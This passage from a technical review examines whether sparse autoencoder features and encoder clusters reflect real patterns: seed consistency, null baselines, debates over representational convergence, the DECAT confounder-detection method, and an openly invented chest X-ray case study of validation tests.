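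The results still show that a high score is weak evidence on its own, and Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs in general. Part of the problem is that, among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any label by chance. Suppose someone has 20 photographs of each of two butterfly subspecies and ranks 16,384 features that have nothing to do with the difference. The best one would still reach a selectivity of about 0.7 on the scale Beattie and colleagues used. With 500 photographs of each, it would reach only about 0.15.

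Chance cannot fully explain the results of Beattie and colleagues' rediscovery test. They had just as many k-means clusters to choose from, but those covered far fewer classes than the sparse autoencoder's features did. A sparse autoencoder with a random encoder would be a closer comparison.

SAEs can also produce interpretable features from untrained networks. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, review 138 studies of SAEs in language processing. One study compared trained language models with models that had random weights, and in several settings the SAEs had similar overall interpretability scores. This is a serious objection to using SAEs to find out what a model has learned. It matters less for finding patterns in data, because an untrained network still responds differently to different inputs, so its features may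 reflect something real in the collection. But these would probably be patterns that can be found without a trained encoder, such as shared words or colours.

### Comparable tests on image encoders

The scored tests all used language models. For CLIP, Korznikov and colleagues only looked at images to compare the SAEs released by Joseph and colleagues with SAEs whose weights were entirely random. They selected rarely active features from four layers. In two layers, some trained features showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but in the other two many trained features were ambiguous, so the difference between trained and random SAEs was not always obvious.

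In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained ordinary SAEs and two kinds of null baseline for SigLIP's image encoder, all with 6,144 features and the same sparsity penalty. One baseline had random directions, and the other learned from random vectors with the same correlations as SigLIP's activations but no other structure.

| SAE | Variance unexplained | Features active per patch |
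|---|---|---|
| Trained on SigLIP | 9.6% | 223 |
| Random directions | 14.0% | 929 |
| Trained on random vectors | 10.6% | 819 |

Reconstruction alone barely distinguishes SigLIP's activations from noise, but the number of active features distinguishes them much more clearly. Both baselines used more active features than the activations' 768 dimensions, whereas the ordinary SAE used 223. This suggests that the activations have sparse structure, which the test on language models could not show in this way because it fixed the number of active features. The SigLIP result does not show that each of the 223 features has a meaning, because nobody rated them for interpretability. That part of Korznikov and colleagues' test has yet to be done on image–text encoders.

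### Features that depend on the random seed

Training an SAE starts from random values set by a number called the seed. If SAEs found the one true set of features, every seed would lead to the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once by comparing the features' directions and once by comparing the encoder's patterns. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each comparison.

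Only 42% of features were shared between SAEs trained with different seeds. In a larger SAE with 131,000 features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Longer training increased the overlap, and adding more features reduced it.

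Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 in a test on new passages. The other SAE had no similar feature. A single run can therefore miss patterns that would have been easy to interpret.

The same thing happens with image encoders. Li tested 640 features from five SAEs by removing each one from the encoder's activations, then removing its closest match in an SAE trained with another seed, and comparing how the two removals changed the encoder's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first change.

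| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

No feature passed when its match came from an SAE with random directions, but this was a weak control, because removing one feature can hardly have the same effect as removing another that points in a nearly perpendicular direction. The more useful result is that pairs with similar directions could also fail. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with the most similar directions and encoder patterns failed, often because the two features were active on different parts of the image or with different strengths.

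Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a more optimistic interpretation. They prove that, if activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, a larger SAE should keep the common features of a smaller one and add rarer ones. They tested this on embeddings of 90 million texts with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAE had a match in every larger one. K-means clusters, by contrast, became smaller as their number grew. Between 26% and 59% of features also matched between SAEs trained on different collections of text, compared with at most 15% for PCA.

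These findings conflict less with Paulo and Belrose's than they seem to. Finding matches for most of 4,096 common features does not show whether the other 127,000 in the largest SAE would also have matches. Peng and colleagues found that common features were the most likely to persist. Paulo and Belrose similarly found that the most frequently active features appeared with every seed and the rarest with only one, although many in between did not follow this trend. Features for rare patterns are therefore the least reproducible, and those are the patterns specialists are most likely to have missed.

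### Attempts to make features consistent

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the inconsistency to the SAE's encoder, which estimates all the strengths in a single step. Its method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with a search for the best sparse combination for each input, much as Donhauser and colleagues did for pictures of cells. ConSDL then recalculates the strengths without the sparsity penalty, which would otherwise make them too small. It also discourages similar directions for features that are active together.

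On artificial data, ConSDL recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Ordinary SAEs did well with few, equally common features but poorly with many features of unequal frequency, which may explain why earlier studies of this kind disagreed. On activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and two small language models, ConSDL's matched directions from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, 17.6% better than the average of six existing designs but only 1.9% better than the best of them. The strengths improved more, by 13.3% over the best existing design.

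In CLIP, ConSDL found about 9,000 consistent features, where a plain SAE found 4,000. Many of ConSDL's features were more specific. A large ConSDL dictionary had several features for golden retrievers instead of one, including features for fur, tails and puppies. ConSDL's search makes training slower, and the researchers have not tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

Consistency can also be a misleading goal. When Choi and colleagues left out the rule against similar directions, the consistency score for CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but nearly half of the features were duplicates. An earlier remedy requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activations. A later study that Li cites attributes its stability to how training started and how the researchers measured stability. Lamsiyah and colleagues also point out that finding a feature in several runs does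 not validate its meaning. A feature for a hospital's stain or for high-norm tokens could appear with every seed.

### Useful features that are not unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a definitive list of what the network uses. A feature can be useful even if other SAEs don't find it. Suppose only one SAE out of three has a feature for juvenile gulls. If people who label new photographs confirm that the feature responds to juvenile gulls, it can still be used to find them. *Position* defends unreliable features on the same grounds.

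The argument works for a pattern that someone has found and checked. It does not justify concluding that a pattern is absent, because another seed might have produced the missing feature. It also does not justify conclusions about how many patterns exist, so finding five features for types of tumour does not justify saying that there are five types.

An analyst searching for new patterns can use the inconsistency by training several SAEs and pooling their features, as Beattie and colleagues did for the butterflies. Pooling finds candidates that a single run would miss, but it also produces more near-copies and chance matches. A pooled list therefore needs a stricter threshold, which the analyst can set by running the same search on shuffled labels.

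## Testing whether a pattern exists outside the model

A cluster or feature can come from the encoder, from the way people collected the data or from the analysis. No single test excludes all three, so an analyst has to combine several. These seven are roughly in order of how much they reveal about the world outside the model:

| Test | What it can exclude | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis on data from a new source | Quirks of one collection | Artefacts common to both sources |
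| Repeat it with an encoder trained differently | Quirks of one network | Artefacts in the images, and biases in training data that both encoders used |
| Compare the result with a null baseline | Chance and the analyst's freedom to choose | Any real regularity, including a scanner's |
| Check all recorded collection variables | Recorded batch effects | Unrecorded ones |
| Edit the input | Wrong ideas about what the encoder responds to | Properties of the picture that have nothing to do with the subject |
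| Measure the pattern without the encoder | Patterns that exist only among the activations | Effects of how people took the picture |
| Predict a new observation | Most artefacts, and explanations made up afterwards | Wrong ideas about the cause |

Repeating the analysis and comparing it with a null baseline show only that a result is reproducible and better than chance. Researchers can look for its cause by editing the inputs or by comparing the clusters with variables that describe how the data were collected. They can also measure the pattern and test predictions about it without the encoder. It makes sense to run tests that need little time or compute early, even if they provide weak evidence.

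### A cluster of chest X-rays

An invented example shows how the tests work together. An analyst uses an image–text encoder to embed chest X-rays of 40,000 patients at one hospital, then runs k-means with 50 clusters. The X-rays have labels for pneumonia, fractures, fluid and tumours, but one cluster of 1,000 X-rays matches none of these. In most of them, the ribs look closer to horizontal than in other patients. The hospital's records show that 12% of the patients in the cluster came back with breathing problems within a year, compared with 5% of all other patients. No other cluster has such a high rate.

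The analyst first obtains 10,000 X-rays from a second hospital and assigns each one to the nearest of the 50 centroids. The cluster receives 230 of them, but this is little evidence of a pattern, because every X-ray must be assigned to some cluster. The readmissions are more informative. Of the 230 patients, 25 (11%) were readmitted with breathing problems, compared with 5% of the others, so the link is not limited to the first hospital. But both hospitals take about 16% of their X-rays at the bedside with portable machines, and any effect those machines have on the images would appear in both collections.

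Next, the analyst clusters the original X-rays with an encoder trained on images alone. One of the new clusters has 900 X-rays, and 540 of them were in the original cluster. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share only about 23 X-rays (1,000 × 900 / 40,000).

### Why agreement between encoders is weak evidence

This overlap is weaker evidence when the two encoders have more in common. Suppose a real pattern would appear with both encoders 90% of the time, and an artefact only 10% of the time. Finding a pattern with both then multiplies the odds that it is real by nine. If the encoders learned from many of the same images, an artefact might appear with both 60% of the time, and the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.5.

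*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports experiments that support this concern. Pairs of models were trained on data that overlapped to varying degrees, with the amount of data, the task and the architecture kept the same. The more the data overlapped, the more similar the models' activations were, as measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA takes the similarities between all pairs of inputs in each model, compares them across the two models, and gives a score from 0 to 1.

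Models can also have similar representations because of their architecture. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The untrained models had learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must have come from their architecture and the inputs.

A fully independent second encoder is hard to find. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that completely separate training data is not achievable for today's large models, and calls it an open question how to distinguish the effect of shared data from that of a shared world.

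### Whether strong models converge

A more optimistic explanation for agreement is that strong encoders have all learned about the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, images and texts are the shadows.

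The researchers measured agreement by the share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common:

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the *k* inputs closest to input *i* in models A and B. Among 78 vision models, the ones that could do more tasks were more alike. On 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, language models that were better at predicting text also had more neighbours in common with vision models, including vision models trained without text.

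Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for this. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, larger networks are more likely to be capable of the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised world. Certain kinds of contrastive training make the similarity of two observations reflect how much more often they occur together than chance would produce:

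$$f(a)\cdot f(b)\approx\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

where *c* is a constant. If every event had exactly one image and one description, the right-hand side would be the same for images and texts, so both encoders would learn the same similarities. Real captions do not meet this condition, because many different pictures fit the same caption. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this. They also point out that their highest score between language and vision models was only 0.16 out of 1, and leave open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement.

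In 2026, several groups challenged the evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large models can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Longer embeddings raise CKA by chance, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best score. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions among the images and recalculated the scores many times:

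$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where τ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. Before the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models was 0.86. Afterwards it was 0.45. For shared neighbours the correlation stayed near 0.85. Better models therefore seem to agree more on which inputs are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

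Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned even the agreement on neighbours. When they searched among 15 million image–text pairs instead of 1,024, the share of ten nearest neighbours common to an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For pairs of models with the same kind of input, it stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, the closest match may be a car in the same pose for an image model, but a caption about the same make for a language model. Agreement hardly changed when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, so the two kinds of model share broad categories.

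The dispute is partly about definitions. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger collection, which explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found. They also show that correcting the best score out of many pairs of layers can remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance, the corrected trend kept its original direction, so they consider convergence of the overall geometry an open question.

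*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that models' representations converge as "overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what they converge to. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), some of the measured agreement may come from spurious correlations. The most relevant result for discovery may be in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), which compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. The best models represented familiar structures similarly. On structures very unlike their training data, nearly all the models collapsed onto a representation with little information, so agreement on those structures would be very weak evidence that a pattern exists outside the models.

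Two strong encoders should therefore find many of the same broad groups, most of which people already know. The case that encoders converge is weakest for fine distinctions and unusual inputs, where unknown patterns are more likely. An image pattern that is missing from a text encoder's neighbours may still be real, and agreement between two image encoders is too common to be strong evidence that a pattern is real. In the X-ray example, both encoders had learned from the same public collections, so the analyst treats the 540 shared X-rays as weak support.

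### Shuffled records and portable machines

The analyst noticed the cluster because it had the highest readmission rate of the 50 clusters, and the highest of 50 rates will look striking even if all the differences are random. To see how high the top rate gets by chance, the analyst shuffles the readmission records among the patients 1,000 times and notes the highest cluster rate each time. This rate is typically about 7% and never reaches 10%, so chance is a poor explanation for the cluster's 12%. Finding out whether the cluster is a separate group or one end of a smooth range still requires the methods in the previous section.

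The analyst then compares the cluster with every variable the hospital recorded, including the machine, date, ward, age and sex. The machine stands out. Portable machines took 45% of the X-rays in the cluster but only 15% of the others:

| Machine | Readmitted, in the cluster | Readmitted, all others |
|---|---|---|
| Portable | 45 of 450 (10.0%) | 585 of 5,850 (10.0%) |
| Fixed | 75 of 550 (13.6%) | 1,365 of 33,150 (4.1%) |
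| Both | 120 of 1,000 (12.0%) | 1,950 of 39,000 (5.0%) |

Among patients X-rayed with a portable machine, being in the cluster makes no difference. These patients are usually sitting up or lying in bed, and the beam often meets the chest at an angle, which makes the ribs look flatter. The 450 portable X-rays are therefore probably in the cluster because of the angle. They include 240 of the 540 X-rays that both encoders grouped together, so the second encoder reproduced the artefact too.

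The link with readmission is stronger among the other 550. Comparing them with patients of the same age and sex on the same machines raises the comparison rate from 4.1% to 6.0%, so age and sex explain about a fifth of the difference. Something the hospital did not record could still explain the rest.

### DECAT and unrecorded confounders

A confounder is a variable that creates a misleading link between two others. For example, the type of X-ray machine might create a misleading link between flat ribs and illness. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues, 2026) presents DECAT, an AstraZeneca method for detecting confounding without knowing its source. It examines how well embeddings predict an outcome, which for the X-rays would be readmission rather than cluster membership.

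DECAT assesses each outcome and each kind of data separately, and distinguishes four scenarios. A *shared* signal is stable and also appears in other kinds of data. A *modality-specific* signal is stable but appears in only one kind of data, such as tissue slides. A *spurious* signal comes from a batch effect or another confounder. The fourth scenario is *no signal*. If the evidence fits none of these, the result is "indeterminate".

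The decision rests on five metrics, each compared with a null baseline made by shuffling:

| Metric | What it measures | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement ($A_{\text{norm}}$) | How much more similar the two embeddings of one patient are than those of different patients | Necessary for shared signal |
| Prototype consistency ($B_{\text{norm}}$) | Whether a patient is equally similar to a typical case in both kinds of data | Reported but not used |
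| Localisation ($\Delta_{\text{shared}}$) | AUROC from the shared part of the embedding minus AUROC from the modality-specific part | Separates shared from modality-specific signal |
| Transfer ($P_{\text{transfer}}$) | Whether classifiers trained on two groups of patients rank a third group in the same order | Necessary for any signal |
| Stability ($D_{\text{quantile}}^{\text{task}}$) | How far the classifier's scores shift between two groups | A large shift indicates spurious signal |

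DECAT calculates stability by converting each patient's score to a percentile in a reference group, then measuring the distance between the percentiles of two other groups, B and C. If everyone in C were 20 percentile points higher than their counterparts in B, the distance would be 0.2.

DECAT first checks for agreement between the two kinds of data, then for any predictive signal, then for its location, and finally for transfer and stability. It assigns the scenarios in this order:

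1. *Spurious*, if the signal transfers but is unstable.
2. *Shared*, if the signal transfers, is stable, lies mainly in the shared part, and the two kinds of data agree.
3. *Modality-specific*, if the signal transfers, is stable and lies mainly in the modality-specific part.
4. *No signal*, if the embeddings predict the outcome no better than chance.

Checking for spurious signal first is deliberately cautious, because it reduces the number of false claims of shared biology.

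### Trials on simulated and real patients

Steiner and colleagues first simulated patients with two kinds of data, standing for tissue slides and gene activity. Each simulated slide was a mixture of four parts:

$$x_h=\beta_sA_sz_s+\beta_hA_hz_h+\beta_bA_b\,b+\epsilon_h$$

Here $z_s$ is biology that affects both kinds of data, $z_h$ is biology that affects only the slides, *b* is the batch effect and $\epsilon_h$ is noise. The matrices *A* are random, and the weights β set the strength of each part. The researchers chose which part determined the outcome, so they knew the correct scenario.

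They trained 2,555 models and ran 589,050 evaluations. Some of the models were entangled, with a single embedding that mixes everything. These were a CLIP-type model and canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions along which two kinds of data correlate most. The others were factorised, with separate shared and modality-specific parts. With 1,000 patients in each evaluation group, DECAT gave these results:

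| True scenario | Correct, entangled models | Correct, factorised models |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 96% | 60% |
| Spurious, from direct confounding | 46% | 44% |
| No signal | 96% | 95% |
| Modality-specific | 0% | 31% |

With entangled models, DECAT wrongly reported shared signal in 16% of the cases where there was none. It almost never did so with factorised models, mainly because it returned "indeterminate" in uncertain cases. For CCA, the rate of false claims rose from 1% with the weakest signal to 24% with the strongest, and from near zero with 50 patients per group to 22% with 1,000. More data made the signal easier to detect, but it did not make the method more reliable as it normally would, because an entangled embedding has no separate parts that could show where the signal came from.

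The 0% for modality-specific signal is largely a result of the procedure. DECAT skips localisation for entangled models, and these models are trained to make a patient's two embeddings agree, so nearly any stable signal counts as shared. An analyst using CLIP should therefore not interpret agreement between images and text as evidence of a common cause.

The real data came from 8,979 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas with 32 types of cancer. The researchers trained the models on embeddings of tissue slides and gene activity from 4,938 patients and evaluated them on the rest. The rate of false claims of shared signal rose to 83–84% for the entangled models and to 12% for the factorised models that separated the parts most strongly. Part of the increase occurred because the evaluation groups were random and had similar mixtures of cancers, so the stability metric had almost no shift to detect.

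In a further test, the researchers predicted three properties from the CLIP-type slide embeddings. When they compared patients only with others who had the same cancer, the AUROC fell by 0.24 for the number of mutations, 0.08 for age and 0.06 for mutations in the gene TP53. Much of the apparent success in predicting the number of mutations therefore came from recognising the type of cancer. DECAT had no access to the cancer types, but it consistently classified this signal as spurious once about 40% of one evaluation group came from the quarter of patients with the most mutations. The AUROC in that group was still high.

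That test can give a false alarm, because a group chosen for its many mutations would get higher scores even from a classifier that detected mutations perfectly, and the stability metric would register the shift. A "spurious" result is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of confounding. Results from five pathology encoders and 16 genes provide better support. DECAT's warnings were most frequent for the combinations that lost the most accuracy within cancer types (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94). Within breast cancer alone, however, the warnings also became more frequent as the classifiers became more accurate, and Steiner and colleagues acknowledge that this partly reflects statistical power.

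DECAT detects only confounders that change between the groups, which is its most important stated limit. When the simulated shift was unrelated to the confounder, DECAT identified only 4–5% of confounded signals. For entangled models, it classified 72% of confounded signals as shared, up from 22%. The two hospitals in the X-ray example use portable machines equally often, so DECAT would probably have missed that artefact too.

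DECAT also identified only 5–20% of spurious signals that entered through a proxy, such as a staining difference mixed with real biology. It needs a separate embedding for each kind of data to tell shared from modality-specific signal. The tests on real patients cover only cancer, and the simulation assumes that biology and batch effects are independent, which makes them easier to separate than in reality. Steiner and colleagues say that even a "shared" result does not establish a biological mechanism, and they recommend using DECAT alongside checks on known confounders.

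### Editing and measuring the X-rays

To find out why the encoder groups the 550 X-rays from fixed machines, the analyst edits them. Blanking out the printed text and the borders moves only 11 (2%) to another cluster. Warping the pictures so that the ribs slope 10 degrees more steeply moves 385 (70%), while an equally large distortion that leaves the slope unchanged moves 44 (8%). The slope of the ribs, or something that changes with it, therefore largely determines the assignment. Kauffmann and colleagues ran the same type of test with added logos, and Dreyer and colleagues did so with a red tint.

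Editing X-rays shows what the encoder responds to, but warping the ribs also changes the shape of the lungs, and the edited images don't show real patients. The analyst therefore asks two people to measure the angle between one rib and the horizontal in each unedited X-ray, without telling them which X-rays are in the cluster. The average is 14 degrees for 200 X-rays from the cluster and 24 degrees for 200 others from the same machines, with a standard deviation of 6 degrees in both groups. If we pick one X-ray at random from each group, the one from the cluster has the flatter rib about 88% of the time.

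The flat ribs are therefore in the pictures, not just in the activations. Measurement alone would not have exposed the earlier artefact, because the ribs in the 450 portable X-rays measure just as flat. The angle of the beam makes them appear that way in the picture.

### A prediction and a verdict

If flat ribs accompany a lung problem, patients who have them should do worse on a breathing test not yet used in the analysis. The analyst writes this prediction down, with a cut-off of 18 degrees, before collecting any results. A third hospital then X-rays 300 new patients standing up at a fixed machine, measures the rib angle by hand and gives everyone the breathing test. Of the 60 patients with flat ribs, 33 (55%) have narrowed airways, compared with 36 of the other 240 (15%). The difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 27 to 53.

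This result does not rely on the encoder, the portable machines or the first two hospitals' records. It does not show that flat ribs cause breathing problems, since a lung disease more likely causes both.

The cluster reflects a known pattern mixed with an artefact. Radiologists already recognise horizontal ribs as a sign of overinflated lungs, which are common in emphysema, a disease that destroys the lungs' air sacs. The pattern was missing only from the labels. If no textbook or study had described it before, the same results would have made it a candidate discovery, and other researchers would have needed to repeat the work. None of the seven tests measures novelty, so the analyst should have shown 20 of the X-rays to a chest radiologist at the start.
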